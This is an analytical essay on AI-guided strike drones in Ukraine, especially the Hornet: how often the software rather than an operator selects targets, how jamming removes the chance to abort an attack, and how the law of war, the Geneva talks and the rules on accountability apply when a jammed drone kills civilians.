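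An officer in Ukraine's Azov corps, which pioneered these long-range attacks, gave a different account on 9 June (Altman, 2026, *Inside Ukraine’s AI-Enabled Drone Campaign Targeting Russian Logistics Deep Behind The Lines*). The officer said that each unit takes a section of road and sends drones there in "hunting mode". Intelligence staff set priorities, such as a type of vehicle with a certain cargo. The software can recognise and attack a target without the operator, but "our policy is that the decision should be made exclusively by the operator". The officer had just said that a person "usually" makes the final decision, which allows for exceptions.

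A reporter's visit to another unit supports the officer's account of the policy. For *How U.S.-made AI Hornet drones paralyze Russian logistics on Pokrovsk front*, Okunev (2026) spent several days with a crew from the Omega special forces. When the crew spotted a military vehicle, the operator gave a "confirm" command and placed a cursor over it, and the drone then guided itself to impact. In *American Hornet*, which draws on Russian studies of wreckage and on press reports, Shumlianskyi (2026) also writes that the software displays what it has detected and the operator decides what to attack. The German newspaper BILD described the same sequence in April, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Deploys Ex-Google CEO-Backed AI Hornet Drones Against Russian Logistics*.

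Other sources say the software does more. Euromaidan Press' *So many Ukrainian AI drones are hunting Russian trucks* (2026) reported in May that the Hornet sends video to its operators but finds targets and steers into them "all by itself". In Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* (2026), a republished France 24 report, George Barros of the Institute for the Study of War said that the Hornet can select a Russian truck even without a connection to the pilot, but that the precise role of AI remained unclear. Perennial Autonomy declined to comment to France 24 on how the drone is piloted.

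Most of these accounts are compatible if the Hornet can select targets but crews normally choose them. The Straits Times column appears to present what the Hornet can do as what it did in the June strikes. Some Hornets may have chosen their own targets that month, but the column offers no evidence of a particular case.

The published videos can't settle whether Hornets have hit targets without a working link. A Hornet destroys itself when it hits a truck, so footage from its own camera survives only if a link sent it back during the flight. If the link failed before the strike, there would be no footage of the hit unless a second drone filmed it. Many videos show a red square around a truck, but the square doesn't show whether a person or the software made the final choice.

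When an operator does choose the truck, the decision comes much closer to impact than one made before a long search. Shumlianskyi puts the lock-on distance at 300 to 500 metres, the cruising speed at 100 to 120 km/h and the top speed in a dive at 200 km/h, so the drone takes about 5 to 18 seconds to arrive. If a jammer on the truck cuts the link straight after the operator confirms the target, an ambulance driving at 50 km/h could cover 75 to 250 metres before the drone hits.

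Shumlianskyi mentions that drones using the lock have missed because the automatic system failed to take small obstacles into account, much like the failure in Zaporizhzhia. He also mentions cases where a Hornet changed its target and attacked infantry. He suggests that soldiers guarding the roads may be on the list of priority targets, but an operator could also have redirected the drone. If the software switched targets after an operator had confirmed a vehicle, the drone attacked people whom nobody had selected.

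Russian claims about the Hornet have varied depending on whether the message was to portray the drone as a menace or to play it down. Фещук (2026), in *Эксперт объяснил принцип наведения американских дронов Hornet*, a report for the Russian state broadcaster's news site, quoted the drone designer Dmitry Kuzyakin as saying that the Americans had handed the choice of target entirely to software, which might hit a bus full of children. In October, Lenta.ru's *Миф об «умном ИИ» в дроне ВСУ Hornet развеяли* (2026) quoted Kuzyakin as saying that the drone used preset navigation and recognition algorithms instead of "smart AI". Both statements could be technically true, since a preset algorithm can still pick the wrong vehicle, but neither is evidence about who chose the targets in June.

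The operator's confirmation may not always involve much thought. On busy days the Omega crew launched its first drone within minutes of waking at 5 a.m. and worked until the crew reached its physical limits. Andrew Hoskins of the University of Edinburgh told UNITED24 Media that the human in the loop was "a nonsensical argument", because operators are under constant pressure to defer to the machine. His claim is too strong to apply to Hornet crews without evidence of how often they reject the software's suggestions, since a crew that rejected one in five would be exercising a very different kind of judgement from one that accepted them all.

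### How common autonomous selection is

In June 2025, the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) described both armies as still racing to develop AI drones. The institute found that neither was fielding them at scale, as quoted in Business Insider's *Ukraine says the drones that hit Russian aircraft used AI*. The same article reports a Ukrainian claim that drones used AI to find and strike Russian aircraft after losing their signal. These drones had a link at first, unlike those in Bakhmut and Zaporizhzhia. The claim alone does not establish whether the software chose the aircraft or found ones that people had already picked.

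AI guidance has spread quickly since then. A New York Times investigation, summarised in Newser's *Ukraine's AI-Driven Drones* (2026), had found by January that drones on both sides sometimes completed the last seconds of an attack on their own. In June, *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* (Valle, 2026) reported that people still flew the drones manually and that neural networks steered the last part of the flight.

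Ukraine's Ministry of Defence says in *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones* that successful strikes using AI guidance have increased tenfold since the start of the year, and that a human still makes the decision to strike. These are the ministry's own claims, and a tenfold rise means little without the starting number. The ministry made them when announcing tests of guidance modules against moving ground targets. Six of the seven companies passed, according to the OECD's *Ukraine Tests and Deploys AI-Guided Autonomous Drones in Military Operations* (2026), published in September.

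Meduza also wrote in August that the armies had used machine vision at scale only in the final stage, after an operator had chosen the target. According to Ukraine, Russia has been testing drones that select their own targets in Zaporizhzhia since May. Former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov said that Ukraine was also testing such systems, in Russian-occupied Crimea. Meduza knew of no reported deaths from them.

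Autonomous selection therefore still appears to be rare, although the capability is not. *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026) cites a defence source who said that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornets in the three months to September. If they have the capability the Azov officer described, thousands of drones can already, on their own, select and attack a truck, and they are restrained mainly by policy, which a commander can change much faster than a factory can redesign a drone.

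UNITED24 Media reports that Ukraine's defence ministry prohibits fully autonomous operation and requires a person to verify targets in the final stages of interception. However, it also reports that Ukraine has no official policy or framework for AI-driven autonomous weapons. It is not clear how the ministry reconciles its prohibition with the tests in Crimea.

### Why Ukrainian commanders want autonomy and fear it

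Jamming is the reason usually given for autonomy. Euromaidan Press reports that more units are turning to AI-assisted drones because jamming can interrupt control of the larger FP-1 and FP-2 drones, which pilots fly by video. But the Azov officer estimated that electronic warfare made up only about 10% of the effort to counter drones. Russian forces also use nets, interceptor drones and hundreds of people with shotguns. The officer valued AI at least as much for helping with navigation and target identification, and for letting a crew launch several drones at once.

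This last advantage matters because trained people are scarce. *War in Ukraine* (Rzheutska, 2026) quotes Mykola Bielieskov of Ukraine's National Institute for Strategic Studies as saying that every unit involved in medium-range operations was short of them. Software that spares a crew from watching every kilometre of road lets the same people cover more of it. But Bielieskov's own point was that even the best technology can't reach its potential without specialists. Azov's experience supports him, since its soldiers had to modify the Hornets themselves to extend their range.

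The Kyiv Independent sees no chance that Ukraine will soon let its deep-strike drones select their own targets, even though the case for autonomy should be strongest for drones that fly beyond radio range. Azhnyuk, who would presumably profit from wider use of AI, said that "massive deployment" of full autonomy was nowhere in sight.

Two Ukrainian commanders have warned about autonomous drones. Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone forces, called them a "plague of the third millennium" in September and said humanity was gradually losing control of AI in combat, 24 Канал reported. Colonel Serhiy Minaiev, who commands the air defences in Zaporizhzhia, told Kramer that the new drones were "a risk for the whole world". Minaiev was talking about a Russian weapon, so his remark also serves Ukraine's case against Russia. That motive is a less likely explanation for Brovdi's warning, because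 his own forces stand to gain from the technology. The Azov officer gave a more practical reason for keeping people involved, saying the unit did not want to rely too much on AI.

### Feasibility, failure and missing error rates

The Bakhmut and Zaporizhzhia cases are evidence that a cheap drone with no link can reach a chosen place and attack, or at least try to. The Zaporizhzhia case also shows that such a drone can kill bystanders without misidentifying anything. One well-documented case is enough to establish that a failure is possible, but estimating how often it happens requires knowing how many drones flew and what happened to each.

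If Kokhanovskyy's account is accurate, and if each hit took one drone and the other seven drones failed, the hit rate was three in ten, with a 95% confidence interval of 7% to 65%. The inspectors reported only military targets among the three hits, but even if all three hits were correct, that is too few to rule out a weapon that picks the wrong target 60% of the time. For Zaporizhzhia, Ukrainian officials said that some of the test drones exploded and others did not, which is not enough to calculate a rate.

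The Hornet campaign is far larger, but outsiders see little of it. BBC News confirmed footage of at least 14 strikes on supply vehicles in one week in May (*Ukraine using AI drones to strike vital convoys supplying Russian troops*, 2026). The monitoring group Tochnyi located 130 such strikes that month, up from 55 in April (*How Ukraine's new middle strike drone campaign aims to strangle Russian logistics*, Kyiv Independent, 2026). These counts include other kinds of drone. Ukraine was using more than 3,000 Hornets a month over the summer, so the located strikes probably represent a few per cent of flights at most. Units also choose which videos to publish, and they have little reason to post one of a Hornet hitting a civilian vehicle such as a farm lorry.

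A Russian Telegram channel puts the Hornet's success rate above 80%, according to the France 24 report. Even if that figure is right, it may count any hit on the vehicle the drone locked on to as a success, whether or not the vehicle was military. Calculating an error rate would require a record of every target the drone selected, including those it selected while out of contact, and a check of what each one was.

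Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that nobody can verify what a drone saw or targeted after a jammed mission. That is usually true when the drone explodes and nobody else was watching, but some of the drones in Zaporizhzhia failed to explode, and investigators could read the unencrypted computer from the strike. Ukraine may therefore have learned more about how these drones behaved than the Russian crews who launched them.

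## When the law permits use with reduced human control

The law of war does not generally require that someone be able to recall a weapon after launch. Its most detailed rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The parties include Russia, Ukraine, Australia and every NATO member except the United States and Türkiye. Israel and Iran are also not parties.

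A state outside the Protocol still has to follow customary law, the unwritten rules that states observe because they believe the law requires it. In a 2005 study, *Customary International Humanitarian Law*, the ICRC found that nearly all the Protocol's rules on attacks had become custom. The American government disputed the study's methods but accepts that its forces must observe distinction and proportionality and take feasible precautions.

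| Rule | Protocol I | What someone has to decide | States outside the Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons review | Article 36 | Whether using the weapon would be illegal in some or all circumstances | Customary status disputed; the United States reviews weapons under its own policy |
| Ban on indiscriminate attacks | Article 51(4) | Whether the attack has a specific military target and its effects can be limited | Bound by custom |
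| Verification | Article 57(2)(a)(i) | Whether the target is military | Bound by custom |
| Proportionality | Articles 51(5)(b) and 57(2)(a)(iii) | Whether the expected civilian harm is excessive | Bound by custom |
| Choice of weapon and method | Article 57(2)(a)(ii) | Whether a practicable alternative would spare more civilians | Bound by custom |
| Cancelling or suspending | Article 57(2)(b) | Whether new information means the attack must stop | Bound by custom, which the ICRC words as doing "everything feasible" to stop |

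### From the weapons review to the launch

Lawyers review a weapon long before it reaches commanders. The ICRC's 1987 commentary on the Protocol says they must consider the weapon's normal expected use but need not foresee every misuse. In Ukraine, losing the link is part of normal use, so a review that assumed a working link would not assess the weapon as crews use it. Reviewers can also attach conditions, such as allowing a drone to continue to a truck its crew has marked but not to search for another.

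The ban on indiscriminate attacks covers attacks not directed at a specific military objective, weapons that cannot be directed at one, and weapons whose effects cannot be limited as the Protocol requires. A jammed drone that keeps to the marked truck passes the first two tests, and on an empty road it probably passes the third. The maker of the drones near Bakhmut said they would attack everything they saw. If so, they are harder to justify, because the attack would be lawful only if everything in the area was a lawful target.

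A commander limits the effects of a searching weapon by restricting its area, time and target profile before launch. These restrictions have to work against the enemy the commander actually faces, including one who can spoof the weapon's position.

Lawyers also disagree about how much a single "attack" can include. The Protocol defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary and sets no maximum duration or area. If a Harpy's nine-hour search is one attack, the commander can apply the rules once, at launch, but if each dive on a radar is a separate attack, someone ought to apply them each time, which is impossible without a communications link. Article 51(5)(a) sets a partial limit by forbidding bombardment that treats clearly separate military objectives in a town as one. A commander who releases 100 drones over a town to hunt for scattered trucks is arguably doing much the same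 thing.

Verification is simplest when the crew has chosen the target, because they have already judged that the truck is military and the tracker only has to stay on it. With a searching weapon, the commander has to verify in advance that whatever matches the profile in that area will be a lawful target. That is realistic for submerged submarines but much less so for trucks. If there is doubt about whether an army is using something normally civilian, such as a house or a school, Article 52 requires the attacker to presume that it is not. A high recognition score doesn't remove the doubt, because it measures how closely the object resembles the profile, not how it is used. The first legal question about the Zaporizhzhia strike, before any about software, is whether the petrol station was a military objective.

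Proportionality depends on what the attacker could have expected rather than the attack's outcome. In its 2003 *Galić* judgment, the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position could have expected, making reasonable use of the available information. Jamming changes what an attacker can expect because it prevents crews from aborting some attacks. Suppose crews with a good link call off five attacks in every 100 because a civilian has appeared, and jamming cuts 60% of links before the crew can abort. About three of those five attacks would then go ahead. A commander who ignores them because "the crew can always abort" is relying on a precaution that would fail in most such cases.

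The commander must also choose the weapon and method that spare civilians as far as feasible. When Britain ratified the Protocol in 1998, it said it understood "feasible" to mean practicable in all the circumstances, including military ones. A unit with three fibre-optic drones and 40 targets doesn't have to use one on every truck. But if it uses them up on an empty road and then sends a drone with a weak radio link into a village, it will struggle to argue that nothing safer was practicable.

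### Whether foreseeable jamming excuses a lost abort option

Article 57(2)(b) requires an attack to stop if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive. If a jammed drone still transmits video but can't receive an abort command, its pilot could see an ambulance arrive and be unable to stop the attack. Britain's 1998 declaration limits this duty to those with "the authority and practical possibility" to cancel or suspend the attack. On that reading, the pilot has broken no rule. A duty to keep every weapon recallable until impact would also have outlawed artillery, and states have never applied the Protocol that way.

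This excuses the pilot in the last minute but not the commander who launched the attack. A commander who expected jamming had reason to doubt at launch that the attack could be aborted. The commander should have allowed for that in every decision up to and including the launch, and asked whether the attack would be lawful if nobody could stop it. If it would be unlawful and the link was likely to fail, the law counts against launching.

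The general law of state responsibility supports the same conclusion. Under the International Law Commission's 2001 articles, a state can plead *force majeure* when an irresistible force or unforeseen event makes it materially impossible to comply with an obligation. It can't do so if its own conduct helped cause the situation or it had assumed the risk. An army that sends drones towards jammers it knows about would find it hard to argue that losing the link was unforeseen.

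If jamming starts suddenly in a quiet area, the commander could reasonably have relied on the link to supervise the drone. Some drones carry no link at all. Leaving it out isn't illegal in itself and can make military sense, because a drone that transmits nothing is harder to detect. But the commander then can't count supervision as a safeguard, so the limits set before launch have to be enough on their own.

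In some cases, an enemy could make attacks on its trucks unlawful by parking them in a village and switching on its jammers. The law accepts this result because, under Article 51(8), one side's violations don't release the other from its duties to civilians. Article 58 also requires the defender, as far as feasible, to keep military objectives out of densely populated areas and protect civilians from the dangers of military operations. The jammer's advantage is limited, since the attacker may still strike if the target is valuable enough to justify the expected harm, or use a weapon that jamming doesn't affect.

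### Judgement by people or control over effects

The Pentagon's *Law of War Manual*, which gives the American legal position, says that the law of war does not specifically prohibit autonomy in weapons and that the rules on attacks impose obligations on people, not weapons. The law does not require a weapon to determine whether its target is military, but a person must not use the weapon if they expect excessive civilian harm. The manual adds that the duty to take precautions may be more significant for weapons with more sophisticated autonomous functions. Examples of these precautions include monitoring the weapon and making it deactivate after a certain time.

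Michael Schmitt, a specialist in the law of war, argued in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2013) that critics confuse an unlawful weapon with an unlawful use of a weapon. In his view, even a weapon that can't tell a soldier from a civilian could be used lawfully in a remote desert or stretch of sea where there are no civilians, but using it in a town would be unlawful, and the person who sent it there would be responsible.

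At the Geneva talks in March 2026, the American delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care", according to *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) from the Lieber Institute, a law-of-war centre at the US Military Academy. The delegation argued that existing law already requires human judgement where it matters, and that fixed standards of control would handicap forces whose adversaries ignore those standards. Russia also says existing law is enough. It calls human control important but wants each state to decide what form it takes, according to an automatic United Nations transcript.

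The opposing view focuses on what the weapon will do. The ICRC considers it essential to prohibit the use of autonomous weapons whose effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires. It links this prohibition to testing in realistic and variable environments and to targeting functions that are adequately predictable and reliable. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, goes further, arguing that meaningful responsibility requires meaningful human control over the weapon.

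Supporters of the American view have a strong argument about contested environments. Nobody could obey a rule that required control of the environment, or one that required someone to be able to intervene until impact, since the enemy could take that ability away at any time. But the prohibition the ICRC defends requires neither. It applies to effects in the circumstances of use, and a commander can often limit those effects without controlling the environment, by choosing an empty road, a narrow target profile and a short flight.

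The American view also has a weakness, because a person can only judge what they have some basis for predicting. Suppose a commander sends a searching drone into a district where the enemy has repainted its vehicles and nobody has counted the civilian ones. The commander may believe in good faith that the risk is small, but that belief would be little better than a guess. The American wording can protect people only if "care" requires the commander to find out what the risk is or not launch.

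On that reading, the two sides agree on many cases. Both would permit a drone to continue to a marked truck on an empty road, and both should reject an unbounded search of a town. In 2023 the United States itself joined Australia, Britain, Canada, Japan, Poland and South Korea in proposing draft articles on autonomous weapons. Under the articles, states that develop such weapons would have to design them so that people can anticipate and control their effects as the principles of distinction and proportionality require.

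The two sides still disagree about how much uncertainty is acceptable, whether autonomous weapons may target people, and whether a new treaty is needed. On the first point, a test based on effects has the practical advantage of being easier for an outsider to check than one based on good faith, which is mostly a matter of the commander's state of mind. The outsider can ask for the test results, the map and the time of the last reconnaissance picture.

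The Lieber Institute article raises another problem with the American standard, arguing that flexible judgement became nominal oversight in Gaza, where officers reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each recommended target. That case involved decision-support software, not jammed weapons, but a rushed approval is even more harmful when a weapon may lose its link, because the decision before launch could be the only one a person makes. The article also says that American policy requires commanders and operators to keep the ability to intervene and override when necessary, but the Pentagon's directive requires that ability only for operator-supervised weapons.

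### British, NATO and Australian wording

America's allies use different words, and some of their policies are clearer about control that people exercise before launch.

| Source | Wording | If a jammed drone continues to the truck its crew chose |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, AI policy of 2022 | "Context-appropriate human involvement" | Can comply, because setting the weapon's parameters may be enough |
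| Britain, defence rulebook of 2024 | "Appropriate human oversight" | Depends on whether oversight has to continue after launch |
| NATO, AI principles of 2021 | "Appropriate levels of judgment and care" | Can comply if the decision to launch was careful |
| Australia, paper for the Geneva talks, 2019 | A "system of control" from design to review after the attack | Can comply, because control is spread over many stages |
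| Geneva experts' draft, December 2025 | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | Can comply if those responsible can anticipate and control the effects |
| ICRC and Stop Killer Robots | "Meaningful human control" | Depends on whether limits set before launch count as control |

The most explicit policy is Britain's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), which says that human involvement could mean real-time supervision or control through the weapon's operational parameters. This wording lets engineers design for a lost link without claiming that the pilot is still in charge, but it gives commanders less help in judging how tight the parameters must be.

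NATO's principles closely resemble the Pentagon's 2020 text and have the same gap, since their clause on disengagement covers only unintended behaviour.

Australia described control as something that many people exercise in turn, including designers, testers, trainers, commanders and those who examine the result. This is a realistic account of how armed forces work, and control of this kind doesn't depend on one radio link. But each person can more easily assume that somebody else has dealt with the risk of jamming, so the approach works only if a named person has to approve what the weapon does when it loses its link.

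### What the Geneva experts agreed

From its second session in 2024, the expert group worked from a draft that its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, kept revising. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, he asked at one consultation whether people must always directly control or oversee a weapon while it selects and engages targets, or whether they could exercise control indirectly beforehand. The phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control" could allow indirect control. Delegations accepted that both judgement and control matter but struggled to agree on wording, according to an analysis by RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore.

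The GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025 prohibited the use of autonomous weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, cause unnecessary suffering or otherwise cannot comply with the law of war. It also prohibited the use of any autonomous weapon where people cannot anticipate and limit its effects as the law requires. For other autonomous weapons, it called for measures to ensure human judgement and control, including a responsible chain of command, legal assessment by a human, limits on the operation and a defined perimeter. States were also to review significant software changes, test the weapons in realistic simulations and reduce automation bias.

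The draft never mentioned lost communications, but its other measures still apply to the jammed drone. The drone must stay within its mission parameters, so losing the link gives it no permission to widen its search. States should ensure that people can deactivate the weapon in time "and/or" build in a mechanism that automatically makes it safe. Because of the "and/or", a timer is enough without an abort button. People must also be able to anticipate and control the weapon's effects, which is harder during a long unobserved flight. Together these measures support limits that work without a link, but they don't specify whether the drone should continue, return or crash when it loses the signal. The Pentagon's 2012 clause on lost communications was more specific.

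The final days of negotiation weakened the text. On 3 September the chair removed a paragraph on manufacturing, acquiring and transferring weapons that can't comply with the law, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), another automatic transcript. He explained that some delegations would not accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" might weaken existing obligations. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion. Switzerland called the text a "minimum substantive basis" for moving forward, while South Korea, France and Canada could accept it as it stood. The chair also trimmed the passages on accountability to avoid interfering in states' internal matters.

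The final text is stricter than American policy in one respect. According to the United Nations transcript, the chair recorded that the text's description of an autonomous weapon depends on what the system "is capable of", not on its designers' purpose or its primary function. If a Hornet can select and attack a truck by itself, it falls within the description even if its crew's policy is to confirm every target. Under the Pentagon's directive, a weapon can avoid senior review if its makers don't intend it to have an autonomous mode. The Geneva description would therefore cover many weapons whose users call them semi-autonomous.

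The chair presented the report the following week and said it included a requirement of control and human judgement, and an account of how people exercise them. But the report creates no obligations. Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that references to control and judgement set no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control of a weapon at every phase. It added that, because it is not a party to Additional Protocol I, it did not accept the text as proof of customary law. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch judged that the report did not reflect all the progress made but was a sufficient foundation for negotiations.

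### The November outcome and the mandate to 2028

Governments met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026 to decide what to do with the report. A bloc of Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the campaign for a binding protocol, and Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating one, according to Jurist. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing law governs these weapons. Every decision needed the consent of all 128 parties, so the United States or Russia alone could block a treaty mandate.

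*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal was weakened. Løvold favours a treaty and so is not neutral, but his account of the outcome matches the news reports. The majority began with a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Friday this had become a "framework protocol", and overnight it became an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the text still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. An hour and a half later, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

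The expert group has a mandate to draft an international instrument by consensus in 2027 and 2028. States will not decide whether it is binding until the drafting is finished. The conference's president, Julien Thöni, told AFP that the work should establish which weapons the law of war can forbid and which it can regulate (The New Indian Express, *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, 2026). The Swiss government called the result a significant step forward, while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear negotiating mandate.

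The disagreement over "negotiate" matters less to a commander today than it did to the diplomats, because no new rule would have applied for years. The drawback of delay is that each state will keep deciding for itself what a drone may do after it loses its link. Two more years of drafting could at least produce a shared rule on that point, but states must still agree by consensus, and those that use these weapons may be reluctant to accept one.

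### Who is responsible when a jammed drone kills civilians

Suppose a crew marks an ammunition truck as a drone's target, and jamming then cuts the link. The drone's tracker loses the truck behind a barn and locks on to a minibus, and the drone kills four people. Nobody chose the minibus as a target or could have stopped the drone after the link was cut.

The operator has probably not committed a war crime. Under the Rome Statute, which governs the International Criminal Court, the crime of attacking civilians requires intent to direct the attack at them, and the operator meant to hit the truck. A military court might still punish carelessness, for example if the operator had skipped a check that would have shown the tracker was faulty.

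The commander is responsible for the decision to launch, so what the commander knew matters. If several drones had already switched targets to civilian vehicles and the commander had read the reports, launching another near traffic could be reckless. In *Galić*, the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that recklessness, but not simple negligence, is enough for the crime of attacking civilians. The Rome Statute generally requires intent and knowledge, which are harder to prove. A separate doctrine makes commanders liable for crimes by subordinates that the commanders should have prevented. It hardly applies here, because a drone can't commit a crime and no subordinate has committed one.

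The manufacturer may be the hardest party to hold liable. After the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, victims' families sued the United States and companies that had helped build the ship's combat system. An American appeals court rejected the claims in *Koohi v. United States* (1992), reasoning that nobody owes a duty of reasonable care to people the military directs force against in combat. American contractors also have a defence if the government approved precise specifications and the product met them. They lose that defence if they knew of a danger and did not warn the government, so a company has good reason to disclose how often its tracker switches targets. Courts in other countries may rule differently.

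The state's responsibility does not depend on convicting anyone. Under Article 91 of Protocol I, a party to a conflict is responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces and must pay compensation for violations if the case demands it. A 1907 Hague convention contains the same rule and binds the United States. The state could have broken the law by fielding the drone without an adequate review, or through a commander who ignored the jamming. But if everyone took all feasible precautions and the tracker failed in a way nobody could have expected, the four deaths may have been an accident that violated no law.

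Even when an attack violates the law, the victims may have no court in which to sue. In 2012 the International Court of Justice held that Germany was immune in Italian courts from claims over its forces' conduct in the Second World War. Families usually need their own government to take up the case. Iran did so after a US warship shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988. Almost eight years later, in 1996, the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million for the 248 Iranians killed, without admitting liability.

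Evidence is another difficulty, because the strike on the minibus also destroyed the drone's computer. A record kept with the crew would survive and could show the target they marked, the limits and lost-link behaviour they loaded, the time of the last reconnaissance picture and when the link failed. The December draft called for internal mechanisms to investigate and report possible violations, but did not require such a record.

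### The accountability gap and war torts

Critics of autonomous weapons call this result an accountability gap. In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that if a weapon's choices are truly its own, it would be unfair to blame the programmer or the commander for a choice neither could predict or control, and pointless to punish the machine. He concluded that such weapons should not be used, because a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for deaths. Human Rights Watch reached a similar conclusion in *Mind the Gap* (2015), after considering the legal obstacles to holding operators, commanders, programmers and manufacturers liable. Some states raised the same worry at the Geneva talks, saying that new rules were needed because existing law places duties on states and individuals, not on machines, as In den Bosch told Reuters in an article carried by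 ThePrint.

One reply is that the responsibility gap is not special to autonomous weapons. Central Command took no disciplinary action over the Patriot shootdowns in 2003, though people were at the controls in both cases. Another is that Sparrow's argument applies to few real weapons. People chose the jammed drone's lost-link behaviour, approved the tracker and launched the drone towards a jammer. They may not have foreseen the minibus, but they could have foreseen that the tracker might switch targets. The gap is therefore narrower than Sparrow suggests, but it remains in criminal law, because a series of small, careless decisions by different people can kill civilians without anyone being guilty of a serious crime.

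State responsibility partly fills that gap, since the law can attribute all those decisions to one state. But it applies only if there was a violation, and the state that launched the drone holds most of the evidence about whether there was one.

Rebecca Crootof, an American law professor, proposed a way round this in *War Torts: Accountability for Autonomous Weapons* (2016). She argued that an autonomous weapon could commit a serious violation without anyone having acted intentionally or recklessly, so no one would be criminally liable. She proposed making states strictly liable instead, meaning they would have to pay whether or not anyone was at fault. In *War Torts* (2022), she extended the proposal to civilian harm from any weapon, including harm from lawful attacks. The wider version suits the minibus case better, because the families would need to show only which state's drone killed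 their relatives, and not that the launch was illegal.

States have accepted strict liability for dangerous technology before. Under a 1972 convention, a state that launches a space object is absolutely liable for damage it causes on the ground, and the Soviet Union paid Canada three million Canadian dollars after a nuclear-powered satellite broke up over its territory. Strict liability in war would be harder for states to accept, because a satellite operator expects to pay rarely, whereas an army might face thousands of claims, some of them false, from territory its enemy controls. The states with the most autonomous weapons would have the most to lose by agreeing, and no court is in place to hear the claims.

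A further objection is moral: a rich state might treat compensation as the price of using an error-prone weapon. Crootof's scheme would therefore have to supplement criminal law, but it could change decisions that criminal law rarely affects. A ministry that had to pay for every minibus its drones hit would have a financial reason to find out how often their trackers switch targets, and to make a drone abort when it loses the truck.
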